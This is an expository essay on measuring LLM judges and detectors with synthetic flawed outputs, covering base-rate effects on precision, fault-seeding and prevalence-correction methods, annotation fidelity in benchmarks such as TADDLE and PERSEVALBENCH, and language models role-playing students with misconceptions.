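Suppose a detector flags 90% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. If half the outputs are flawed, 90% of its flags are correct (0.45 / 0.50). If 2% are flawed, then 1,000 outputs include 20 failures, of which it flags 18, and 980 sound outputs, of which it flags 98. Only 18 of the 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct, although the detector is no worse. Expecting 90% in both cases is the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980.

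In *HalluPeer* (2026), experts found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 authentic peer reviews, a prevalence of 1.7%. A detector trained on the HalluPeer benchmark caught all 20 with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. It flagged 272 reviews, and about 7% of those flags were correct. It could still be useful, since a person would have to read 272 reviews instead of 1,161. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 (85%) with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, so most of its flags were correct. Which detector is better depends on how harmful a missed hallucination is compared with the time spent reading a sound review. Twenty hallucinations are too few to show whether the two differ in sensitivity, because even a detector that catches all of them could have a true sensitivity of about 84%.

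Prevalence affects the odds that a flag is right, which are s/a times q/(1 − q). For the example detector, s/a is 9, so at a prevalence of 2% the odds are 9 to 49. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests citation-checking tools, found that only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right at that prevalence. It adds that prevalence doesn't change the tools' ranking, because their detection and false-alarm rates don't depend on it.

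That argument holds for rankings by s/a but not for rankings by accuracy. The example detector is 90% accurate at any prevalence. A detector that never flags anything is 50% accurate on a balanced set and 98% accurate when 2% of outputs are flawed, so it would move from last to first in an accuracy ranking.

The false-alarm rate has to transfer as well. The sound half of a manufactured set comes from competent personas, which may write tidier text than the product does. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% on their outputs and 10% on ordinary ones. At a failure prevalence of 2%, the evaluator will predict that 27% of flags are right, when only about 16% are. Evaluators can avoid this error fairly easily by measuring false alarms on ordinary outputs, since most of those are sound.

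### Planted bugs in software

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they wanted to know how many bugs remained in a program after testing. Harlan Mills of IBM suggested planting known bugs before testing began. This method, called fault seeding, uses the share of planted bugs that testers find to estimate the share of natural bugs they have found.

Say an engineer plants 100 bugs, and the testers find 80 of them along with 40 natural bugs. If they found 80% of the natural bugs too, there were 40 / 0.80 = 50 natural bugs, and 10 remain. But if the natural bugs were harder to find and the testers caught only 40% of them, there were 100, and 60 remain. The counts are the same in both cases, so the engineer couldn't tell from them that it was wrong to assume the testers found 80% of the natural bugs.

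The estimate therefore depends on planted and natural bugs being equally easy to find. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, illustrates this with two kinds of fish. If a wildlife service tags 1,000 chub and anglers later catch 50 tagged and 300 untagged chub, the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. The service cannot use the same ratio to count trout unless trout are as easy to catch as chub, or it knows how the two differ. Likewise, a judge's 80% catch rate on manufactured omissions carries over to natural omissions only if they are equally easy to catch, which has to be tested.

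*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, proposed a partial remedy, which is to sort bugs by difficulty and plant them in the same proportions as the natural ones. In one of its examples, there are 1,900 natural and 100 planted bugs, and each group is 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. The testers find 40% of the easy bugs, a sixth of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, for a total of 551 natural and 29 planted bugs. Dividing 551 by 0.29, the share of planted bugs found, gives the correct total of 1,900 natural bugs, even though the testers found no hard ones. If all 100 planted bugs had been easy, the testers would have found 40 of them, and the estimate would have been about 1,380.

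This is the software version of correcting the mix, and it likewise works only if the engineer already knows the proportion of natural bugs in each category, including the hard ones that testers haven't found. The planted bugs in each category must also be as hard to find as the natural ones.

The 1977 report also describes a method by M. Hyman that requires no planted bugs. Two people search the same program independently. If one finds 20 bugs, the other finds 25 and they have 6 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 6, or about 83. Evaluators can apply the same method to natural failures. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read the same 80 conversations, and they found defects in 15 and 9 of them, with 8 in common. The formula gives about 17 defective conversations, one more than the 16 marked by at least one annotator. The method makes no assumption about planted bugs, but it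 does assume that the two readers' findings are independent. If both tend to notice the same obvious defects, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

### Estimating a failure rate with an imperfect judge

Evaluators also use judges to estimate how frequently a model fails. The share of outputs that the judge flags, r, is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

r = q·s + (1 − q)·a, and therefore q = (r − a) / (s − a).

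The second equation is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method from medical screening. If the example judge flags 11.6% of outputs, the estimated failure rate is 0.016 / 0.80, or 2%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction because the calibration set, used to measure the judge's error rates, can have a different share of failures from the outputs under study. In a simulation, they varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75% while keeping it at 50% in the test set. The correction remained unbiased, while three other estimators that use calibration data did not. An evaluator could therefore calibrate a judge on a balanced set and use it on outputs where failures are rare.

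The correction requires s and a to be the same in both sets, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt may break this condition. Manufactured failures are likely to differ from natural ones in these ways. Suppose the judge catches 90% of manufactured failures but only 40% of natural ones, wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs in both sets, and the true failure rate is 2%. It will flag 10.6% of outputs, and the corrected estimate of the failure rate will be 0.75%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had a separate audit of 288 items but did not use it to correct its ratings, because nothing supported the assumption that the audit's error rates would carry over.

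The correction also fails if the judge's verdict carries no information. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged nothing, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. The agent's language-model judge had detected many such problems, but the check didn't use its scores and flagged only crashes and violations of fixed rules. With r = 0, the formula can't give a failure rate above zero, whatever the true rate is.

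One response is to use a range for each error rate instead of a single value. If the judge flags 11.6% of outputs, the false-alarm rate a is exactly 0.10, and the sensitivity s is between 0.40 and 0.90, then the failure rate is between 2% and 5.3%. If a could also lie between 0.09 and 0.11, the range widens to between 0.8% and 8.4%. When failures are rare, a small uncertainty about false alarms matters more than a large one about sensitivity, because nearly all the outputs are sound. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an extreme case in which 0.1% of items violate a policy, the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, and about half of the flags are wrong.

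*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) turns bounds of this kind into an estimation method. It requires two random samples of outputs from the model under study. People and the judge both label a small sample, and the judge alone labels a much larger one. The method uses the small sample to set lower and upper bounds on s and on a. It then looks for the values of q, s and a that make all the observed labels most likely, keeping s and a within their bounds.

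The bounds are the ends of 75% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true rate with 75% probability, given the labels and assuming every value was equally likely beforehand. For example, if people find 20 failures among 200 outputs and the judge catches 16 of them, the bounds on s are about 0.67 and 0.87. If the judge also flags 18 of the 180 sound outputs, the bounds on a are about 0.08 and 0.13. More human labels narrow the intervals.

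In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. A version that sets separate bounds according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. They are useful but modest, and the method should not be expected to make up for a poor judge combined with very few human labels.

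If the bounds exclude the true error rates, the estimate stays biased however much data the evaluator adds. The mathematical analysis by Shen and colleagues covers fixed values of s and a, not the intervals they use in practice. It shows that the bias from a small error in a is (1 − q)/q times the bias from an equal error in s, or 49 times when the failure rate q is 2%.

Taking the bounds from a manufactured set would reduce the need for human labels, but the bounds may not hold for natural failures. Shen and colleagues mention transferring error rates between tasks only as future work, and manufactured failures would make the transfer particularly risky. A set of several thousand would give very narrow bounds around the judge's sensitivity to manufactured failures. If natural failures are harder to catch, the judge's sensitivity to them will lie outside those bounds, and a larger manufactured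 set will make the evaluator more confident in the wrong value.

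## Human annotation: whether the requested flaw appears, and appears alone

All of these calculations depend on label fidelity, which someone has to measure by reading the outputs. The annotation study behind *TADDLE*, the benchmark of poor peer reviews, is large enough to put limits on both fidelity and isolation, and both are low.

### What the experts found in the reviews

The team selected 50 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, choosing only papers whose official reviewers had disagreed by at least three points. Four models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-30B) reviewed every paper nine times, once under each of six deficient and three competent personas, for a total of 1,800 reviews. Eighteen experts who had reviewed for leading conferences then read the reviews and consulted the papers to check facts. They labelled each review based on its text, regardless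 of which persona the model had been given.

The experts scored each review from 1 to 5. Reviews scoring below 4 counted as deficient and had to carry at least one of six flaw tags, while those scoring 4 or 5 carried none. The guidelines let a review with "minor oversights" score 4, but "minor errors" in describing the paper lower the score to 3. A model could follow its prompt and misread one figure among several fair criticisms, yet its review could still score 4 and carry no flaw tag. The labels therefore show whether a flaw was serious enough to make the review deficient, rather than whether it was present at all.

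The published counts cover two parts of the collection, one for training detectors and one for testing them.

| | Training split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 1,080 | 90 |
| Reviews by deficient personas | 720 | 60 |
| Reviews the experts found deficient | 555 (51.4%) | 28 (31.1%) |
| Deficient reviews with exactly one tag | 194 | 9 |

Deficient personas wrote 720 training reviews, but only 555 training reviews in total were judged deficient. At least 165 of the deficient personas' reviews, or 23%, therefore passed as sound. The same calculation for the test split gives at least 32 of 60, or 53%. If a tenth of the competent personas' training reviews were also deficient, the 23% would rise to 28%.

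It is unclear whether the model or the papers made the test split so much worse. Its 53% figure comes entirely from DeepSeek V3.2's reviews of ten papers, while the other three models wrote the training reviews on the other 40. The team set aside the remaining 630 reviews to keep the splits separate. These include DeepSeek's reviews of the 40 training papers, so their labels could show which explanation is right.

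The counts for single flaws are more informative. Each deficient persona wrote 120 of the training reviews. The experts found carelessness in 85 reviews and a lack of constructive advice in 94. Even if all of those tags fell on reviews by the right persona, 29% of the careless persona's reviews and 22% of the unconstructive persona's lacked the requested flaw. The experts tagged 117 reviews as hostile, so the hostile persona may have produced the requested flaw almost every time.

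Information errors, where the reviewer misreads the paper, show the opposite pattern. The experts found them in 355 training reviews, although only 120 reviews came from the persona meant to make them. At least 235 of the other 960 reviews, or 24%, therefore contained an unrequested information error. The published totals don't show which personas produced these errors. If many came from competent personas, they are close to natural failures, and an evaluator might find them more useful than the requested ones. If they came from the other deficient personas, they may just be a side effect of telling a model to review badly.

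The deficient personas were worse at isolating the requested flaw than at producing it. Each targeted one defect, but the 555 deficient training reviews averaged 1.9 tags, and 361 of them (65%) had more than one. Only 194 had a single tag, so at most 27% of the 720 reviews by deficient personas contained the requested flaw and no other. In the test split, the maximum was 15%. The extra flaws are acceptable if an evaluator only wants to separate poor reviews from sound ones, but not if the goal is to measure a detector's sensitivity to bias, because the detector may have flagged the "biased" reviews for their factual mistakes.

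Part of the overlap is probably real, since a reviewer who misreads a figure will go on to make criticisms that the figure doesn't support. Part of it comes from how the categories are defined. The annotators' guidelines class claiming that the paper lacks something its appendix contains as an information error, and ignoring an appendix that answers the reviewer's concern as carelessness. One sentence in a review can easily do both, and no improvement to the persona prompts would separate them.

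### Which flaws two experts can agree on

To check the labels, two experts independently read 90 reviews of ten papers. They agreed on whether a review was sound or deficient in 76 cases, or 84.4%. Some of that agreement is luck. One expert called 70% of the reviews sound and the other 68%, so even if they had assigned their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the readers covered:

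κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.844 − 0.571) / (1 − 0.571) = 0.64.

Agreement varied widely between flaws. The table gives kappa for each flaw and the number of reviews each expert tagged, calculated from the published agreement statistics.

| Flaw | Tagged by one expert | Tagged by the other | Tagged by both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 9 | 8 | 8 | 0.94 |
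| Unsubstantiated claims | 14 | 13 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Bias | 8 | 12 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Information error | 16 | 23 | 10 | 0.38 |
| Carelessness | 5 | 18 | 3 | 0.19 |
| Lack of constructive advice | 3 | 2 | 0 | −0.03 |

The last row shows why raw agreement can mislead. The experts agreed on 94.4% of the reviews, but only because each thought the flaw was nearly always absent, and they never found it in the same review. *TADDLE* acknowledges that the kappas for carelessness and lack of constructive advice are unreliable with so few cases. Still, one expert saw carelessness in 18 reviews and the other in only 5.

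Readers can spot hostility from a review's wording without opening the paper. Evaluators hardly need manufactured labels for it, because people can label natural reviews quickly and consistently. A ready-made label would save the most work for information errors, since finding one means checking a review against a long technical paper. But information errors are also the hardest flaw to confirm. At least one expert found an information error in 29 of the 90 reviews, and both experts did in only 10.

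Much of this difficulty may come from finding the error, while judging it may be fairly easy. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, had two annotators compare answers from 17 models with verified answers and supporting evidence. Kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. These annotators had the right answer in front of them, but a persona prompt doesn't show which sentence of the review is wrong. If the generator first wrote down the intended error, as in RankJudge, a reader could check one claim instead of thirty.

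The limits of the expert labels also affect how to interpret a detector's score. The tag counts for the 90 double-read reviews match those of the test split exactly, so they are almost certainly the same reviews. *TADDLE*'s own detector matched the test labels on 90.0% of them, more often than the two experts matched each other. The detector is probably no better than an expert at finding flaws. It trained on 1,080 expert-labelled reviews, so it may have learned how these annotators tend to decide borderline cases, or it may have picked up traces of the personas.

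### Using the persona as a weak label

*TADDLE* used the persona as a weak label, one that takes little effort to produce and is often right, for the four sets of reviews that no expert had labelled. Two sets covered papers from other conferences, and two came from other models, Llama 3.3-70B and MiniMax-M2.5. The paper defines a detector's persona-separability as the gap between its flagging rates for deficient and competent personas. A detector that ignores quality should score about 0.

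A detector that agreed perfectly with the expert labels could flag at most 555 of the 720 reviews by deficient personas in the training split, for a separability of 0.77. In the test split, the maximum is 28 of 60, or 0.47. *TADDLE*'s detector scored 0.453 and 0.418 on the two conference sets, 0.427 on Llama's reviews and 0.281 on MiniMax's. The drop for MiniMax could mean that the detector handles that model's writing badly, or that MiniMax more often ignored its persona and wrote a decent review. Either would lower separability, so the score can't be used to decide between them. A detector could also score higher than one that agreed perfectly with the experts by flagging harsh reviews, because the prompt told deficient personas to give lower scores.

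The team uses the measure only to compare detectors on the same set. The most interesting result involves two older detectors designed for human-written reviews. Both had separabilities of about 0.2 on the conference sets, but on Llama's reviews they scored −0.049 and −0.060, meaning they flagged reviews by competent personas more often than reviews by deficient ones. The team concludes that the detectors had learned surface patterns of particular models and were detecting the generator instead of the defect. The fall from 0.2 supports this, but the minus signs probably add little, because with about 600 reviews by deficient personas and 300 by competent ones, a gap of five or six points could arise by chance. It is safer to conclude that these detectors gave no useful information about quality once the generator changed.

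### Why another benchmark reached 88%

Fidelity looks much better in *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether judges can tell when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. In one case, the user first insists on an online-only degree and later accepts a hybrid one, but the flawed response still filters out everything that isn't fully online. The "persona" in the title is the user's. The generator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays an ordinary capable assistant and is told to make one specific error, drawn from nine types.

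Two graduate students read 100 of the flawed responses, each with its conversation and the definition of the intended error, and resolved disagreements by discussion. They confirmed the intended error in 88. Liu and colleagues revised the other 12 and checked them again before including them. The benchmark has 403 flawed responses, and if the same failure rate holds for the 303 outside this sample, about 36 of those still have the wrong label.

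The gap between this result and *TADDLE*'s has several likely causes, and the most important may be what the readers knew. The students were looking for a named error, whereas the reviewing experts had to find whatever was wrong. A second test by Liu and colleagues helps show how much this matters. After the revisions, two other people judged the same 100 flawed responses mixed with 100 sound ones, without knowing which were flawed. They labelled each response as using the user's history properly, too little or too much. They recognised 79 and 73 of the errors, including 94% of those that used too little of the history but only 56% of those that used too much. In some of the misses they chose the opposite error, so they may have sensed a problem and misnamed it. Even so, if their verdicts were the only labels, the same texts would seem to have a fidelity of about 76%.

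Blind readers miss real flaws, but readers who know the intended label may accept a doubtful case because they expect it. Showing the *TADDLE* experts each persona would probably have raised the share of confirmed flaws, both by helping them find real ones and by leading them to accept doubtful ones.

The studies also differed in how they screened texts before people read them. Liu and colleagues had a model check every flawed response and regenerate any that failed, up to three times, with feedback. Verification and quality control cut the 456 planned scenarios to 403. The reviewing experts saw every review the four models wrote on their 50 papers, including the failures.

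Liu and colleagues' benchmark also differs in that some of its errors hardly require the model to answer badly on purpose. To produce a complete omission, they show the generator only the user's last request, so it cannot use a preference mentioned earlier. For a partial omission, they show it one of two requirements. These errors are semi-natural, because the model answers as well as it can with what it has. The requested error is less certain to appear when the generator sees a constraint and must recommend something that breaks it. The students confirmed 12 of 12 partial omissions and 10 of 12 complete ones, but only 8 of 12 explicit violations. Twelve cases per type are too few to prove that explicit violations are harder to produce, but the same difficulty may explain why some reviews by deficient personas passed as sound, since those models saw the whole paper and had to review it badly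 on purpose.

Here too, the requested flaw did not always appear alone. Two readers checked all 130 responses meant to use too little of the user's history and marked those that also used some of it wrongly. Judges had reported the opposite flaw, using too much history, in 26.6% of their verdicts on the 130 responses. Excluding the marked responses lowered this to 21.1%. Secondary flaws therefore explain some of the judges' apparent mistakes, but not most of them.

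### What filtering does to the set

When fidelity is low, keeping only the outputs in which the flaw is clear will probably overstate a judge's sensitivity, because errors that two experts notice independently are likely to be the ones a judge catches too. In the double-read reviews, both experts tagged 10 information errors, and only one expert tagged another 19. Suppose a judge catches 9 of the 10 and 9 of the 19. Its sensitivity is 90% on the filtered set and 62% on the full set. The true figure is uncertain because some of the 19 may not be errors, but 90% is probably too high.

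Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) show in *Tampered ML* that selecting hard cases has the opposite problem. They took proposals for machine-learning experiments from published papers and had a model edit a methodological flaw into a copy of each one. The median edit changed 2% of the text. A judge sees both versions and has to choose the sounder one. The team dropped some pairs that were easy for models, which left 1,858. People with graduate training in machine learning then assessed a sample of 210.

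| How many of three leading models chose correctly | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs people assessed | Share with a valid flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 66% |
| One | 229 | 43 | 74% |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 94% |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 93% |

Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid. The doubtful pairs are concentrated among the hard ones. At the estimated rates, pairs that at most one model got right make up 28% of the benchmark but more than 60% of its invalid or ambiguous labels. About a hundred of the 290 pairs that all three models got wrong may not measure the models' judgement. An evaluator who keeps only the hardest items to make a benchmark last longer will therefore also keep a higher share of bad labels. The estimate is rough because only one person assessed each pair and some of the assessed pairs came from outside the benchmark.

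Difficulty doesn't always signal a bad label, though. *FLAWS*, a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, filtered much more aggressively for difficulty. It had the model that inserted each error judge whether the error was too easy and then try to find it in the altered paper, and it discarded the errors the model found. Only 39% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those by GPT-5 remained. Yet when people checked 59 errors from each model, they judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's to be valid.

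The two results are compatible if the items are hard for different reasons. In *FLAWS*, a model has to find a few altered sentences in a full paper, so it can miss an error that anyone would accept once they saw it. In *Tampered ML*, the two versions sit side by side, so the altered passage is easy to find, but it is hard to decide whether the alteration does any harm. People who rejected a pair usually agreed that the experiment had changed but saw the new version as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. Labels are often poor when people find it hard to judge whether a change is an error, but they can be good even if the error is hard to find.

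A test can still be hard after it has been filtered for clear flaws. Liu and colleagues required every error to have a visible effect on the response, yet the best judge in their reported results recognised only 66.5% of the errors. A judge usually doesn't know what to look for, which makes even a clear flaw harder to find.

Evaluators can partly avoid this dilemma by keeping the doubtful items and labelling them as doubtful. Ebadian and colleagues first had each person choose the sounder proposal, then revealed the planted flaw and asked whether it was valid. The same two steps would work for persona prompts. A reader would first list any flaws in the output, then see the intended label and say whether that flaw is present, absent or arguable. Evaluators could then report a detector's sensitivity separately for flaws the reader found unaided, flaws the reader accepted only after seeing the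 label, and arguable flaws. The further apart these three figures are, the more a single average depends on which items the evaluator kept.

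## Role-play studies: whether a capable model can be wrong in a realistic way

A model told to misread a paper, as some were for *TADDLE*, can still read it correctly. When it makes a mistake, it may have worked out the right answer and then changed a detail. Education researchers have studied this problem closely because they use language models to play pupils for teachers and tutoring programs to practise on. A simulated pupil is of little use if its mistakes differ from those of real pupils, or if it abandons them when first questioned.

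### The epistemic boundary

In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a "competence paradox" in which a broadly capable model has to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject, even though it cannot unlearn the rest. They propose that every simulation should have an explicit "epistemic boundary", which states the concepts, strategies, representations and resources the simulated learner can use at a given point, and the misconceptions or gaps behind the learner's errors.

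*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) includes a student profile that marks the boundary between what the student knows and what he doesn't. Raphael, a third-grader, calculates 325 − 74 as 351 because he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column. He knows his subtraction facts up to 20 and understands place value, but he doesn't understand borrowing and can't check a subtraction by adding. If a teacher asks him for 325 − 30, he should therefore say 315. A model playing him answered 295, which is correct and so breaks the profile.

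Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a valid simulation. The model must apply the misconception wherever it is relevant. Its mistakes and explanations must follow from the boundary and stay stable across similar problems and throughout a conversation. On everything else, it must perform at the learner's level, without expert shortcuts or random errors. These requirements are much stricter than label fidelity, which only requires a finished output to contain the intended flaw. A model that answered 351 to one question and 295 to the next would have full label fidelity on the first answer, even though it had no stable misconception.

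### Asking for less ability

The vaguest kind of persona specifies a level of ability but not which mistakes to make. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested this with 750 reading questions that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had answered. They told six models to answer like a typical 10- to 11-year-old and added that the student might not always be right. The pupils in their comparison group averaged 68.7%, while the models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. They also tried a prompt asking for a below-average student on two models, but it was unreliable, and one model largely ignored it.

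Results in mathematics are similar. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), prompted models stayed within 14 percentage points of the maximum score on SAT algebra questions, whatever profile of strengths and weaknesses they were told to imitate. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that 21 models did not meaningfully suppress their ability when told to play weaker students.

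An evaluator can lower a model's score by other means, but the model may then miss different questions from the ones people miss. Balog and Bakken changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average score matched the pupils', and the resulting errors had almost no correlation with how hard pupils found each question. They did better by having the model note at most four facts from the text and then answer without seeing the text again. This cut the gap in average score from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13. The correlation with question difficulty was still only 0.22 to 0.38, compared with 0.895 between two separate groups of real pupils.

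An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. Three-year-olds often don't realise that Maxi will look for it in the cupboard. The simulated children generally answered better and used more complex language as their stated age rose, and Milička and colleagues concluded that models can play down their abilities to fit a persona.

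That conclusion holds better for some conditions than others. On the chocolate task, GPT-4 was often right even when it played a one-year-old. One simulated two-year-old correctly answered "Cupboard!" and then added a muddled note on why a child of that age would not understand. The task is also famous, with a single obvious wrong answer and a large literature on the age at which children stop giving it. A model that can reproduce such a documented mistake may still be unable to predict which of 750 ordinary reading questions a child would get wrong.

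### A wrong answer and a wrong belief

Models do much better when the prompt names the mistake. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin and Bauer, 2026) tested models on 30 documented Python misconceptions, with one multiple-choice and one true-or-false question for each. One misconception is that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and". A program in the test checks that a list is not empty *and* that its first item is 1. If the list is empty, Python stops after the first check, but someone with the misconception would expect an error when the program looks for the missing item.

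Yeltekin and Bauer told 13 models to answer as if they had the misconception. The six models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose the matching wrong answer on 85% to 97% of the questions. Some smaller models reverted to the correct answer, and Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model tuned for programming, did so 53% of the time. Its written reasoning began from the misconception and then switched to solving the problem. Yeltekin and Bauer attribute this to training on correct code, but the evidence is mixed. The general-purpose Qwen3 of the same size followed the misconception far more often, but among the 7-billion-parameter models, the programming version followed it more often than the general one.

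The high scores were also easier to achieve than they appear. Half the questions were true-or-false, so a model could work out the right answer and choose the other one. The multiple-choice questions already listed the mistaken answer among the options. The experiment shows that frontier models can pick a specified wrong answer, but it doesn't test whether they can reason from the misconception afterwards.

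In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested how simulated students respond to feedback. They gave seven models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, a mathematics problem and a student's wrong answer, and told them to play that student. A simulated teacher then addressed the misconception behind the answer (targeted feedback), addressed a different misconception (misaligned feedback), or said only that the answer was wrong (generic feedback).

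A student with a real misconception should mostly change to the right answer after targeted feedback. Do and colleagues measure this with a selective flip score:

selective flip score = F(targeted) − ½ [F(misaligned) + F(generic)],

where each F is the share of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer. A score of 1 means that it switches only when the feedback is relevant, and a score near 0 means that relevance makes no difference. The table gives results for four of the models on arithmetic problems.

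| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The results for generic feedback are the most informative. Hearing that an answer is wrong doesn't teach borrowing to a pupil who doesn't understand it, but GPT-OSS moved to the right answer 93% of the time, evidently by solving the problem from scratch. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback applied to their reasoning made little difference, and no model scored above 0.14 with either prompt.

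The prompt never named the misconception, so the models had to infer it from the wrong answer before they could tell which feedback was relevant. A follow-up test suggests that this doesn't fully explain the result. When Do and colleagues had the models explain their wrong answers first, several of the stronger ones gave coherent explanations that fitted the misconception, but still abandoned it after any kind of feedback. A more serious limitation is that no real pupils took part. Some pupils would also correct themselves on hearing that they were wrong, so a realistic score is probably below 1, though unlikely to be close to 0.

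Xu and colleagues did describe the misconception in detail, as in Raphael's profile, and still found what they call competence leakage. They studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, all of which contained at least one break with the profile. In the subtraction task, 67% of the breaks consisted of knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had. The team then replayed moments when a simulated pupil had shown too much competence. GPT-5.3, the model used in the original subtraction conversations, broke the profile in 62% of trials when given only the teacher's question and in 88% when also given the preceding conversation.

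Part of that difference may come from how the team chose the cases. Every case had already gone wrong in a conversation, so repeating the conversation was likely to produce more failures than changing the format. For the same reason, the figures do not show how often leakage happens in general. More capable models tended to leak less on the same cases. Extra reasoning did not help, and in conversations GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

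For an evaluation set, it matters whether an example needs one wrong answer or a wrong belief that shapes everything after it. A capable model can supply one wrong answer on request, which is enough for the eclipse example, where the answer wrongly tells readers to wear eclipse glasses for a lunar eclipse. But if the reader then asks about binoculars, a writer who really confused lunar and solar eclipses would say that binoculars need a solar filter, while a model playing that writer might say that they are safe. A judge could then detect the flaw from the contradiction, without knowing anything about eclipses.

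Requiring the flaw to be isolated makes this problem worse. RankJudge accepts a flawed conversation only if the flaw stays in the planned turn, which gives clean labels but excludes any mistake that a model would carry into later turns. An evaluator who wants to test judges on such mistakes has to allow several sentences or turns to change, and should label all of them. It would also help to ask the persona a few related questions and keep the example only if the answers fit the same misconception.

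Evaluators can also script the mistake instead of relying on the persona to maintain it. To make training data, Do and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, how to respond to each type of feedback, such as by defending the wrong answer when the feedback was irrelevant. An automated check rejected 0.2% of the responses to arithmetic problems and 14.6% of those to a second set with finer distinctions between misconceptions, although GPT-4o-mini did the checking too. A model that drops a misconception when given only a persona can therefore often defend it convincingly when the prompt tells it to.

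### The mix of mistakes

Even if each error in a set is plausible, the errors may occur in unrealistic proportions. In *Synthetic Students*, MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 insert errors into correct Java programs and compared them with the errors found in a survey of 37 million students' attempts to compile code. One prompt only asked for errors, another listed the students' common mistakes, and another also gave the frequency of each mistake. GPT-4 produced 125 programs for each prompt. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

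| Error | Students | GPT-4 with frequencies | GPT-4 with list only | GPT-4 unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched parentheses | 33.1 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Wrong types in a method call | 19.4 | 19.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Missing return statement | 14.3 | 17.6 | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| Stray semicolon after "if", "for" or "while" | 2.1 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Errors not in the student survey | 0 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 68.8 |

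The list alone removed most of the errors missing from the survey, and adding frequencies brought the common errors closer to their real shares. MacNeil and colleagues report no significant difference between the students' errors and those from the prompt with frequencies. However, their test statistic matches a comparison of three broad groups: syntax errors, type errors and the rest. Within those groups the differences were large. In the model's output, mismatched parentheses were about half as common as among students, and stray semicolons were nearly four times as common.

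The unguided result also looks worse than it is because the survey covered 18 kinds of mistake but not off-by-one errors, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0. These made up 18.4% of GPT-4's unguided errors. Students make them too, and MacNeil and colleagues based the second half of their study on off-by-one errors by 900 students. An error's absence from the survey therefore doesn't show that it is unrealistic.

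A model's individual errors can look convincing even when their range is too narrow. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, told five models to write programs for 37 exercises, with exactly one logical error in each program. Without knowing the source of each program, two annotators then rated 205 by students and 196 by Claude Sonnet 4, whose errors had been among the closest to students' code. They took 83.7% of Claude's programs for students' work and rated its errors as more plausible than the real ones, at 4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale.

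The 83.7% is hard to interpret because Keramati and colleagues do not report how often the annotators correctly identified students' programs. If they answered "student" nearly every time, the figure would be weak evidence about Claude. The types of error are more informative. Faulty conditions, such as a wrong comparison in an "if" statement, made up 46.4% of Claude's errors and 24.9% of the students'. Only 7.1% of Claude's errors fell into a residual category that included programs with several interacting mistakes, compared with 28.3% of the students'. Keramati and colleagues describe the model as an "idealized novice" who makes tidy, textbook mistakes. The instruction to make exactly one error must account for some of this tidiness, and most persona prompts for evaluation sets contain a similar instruction.

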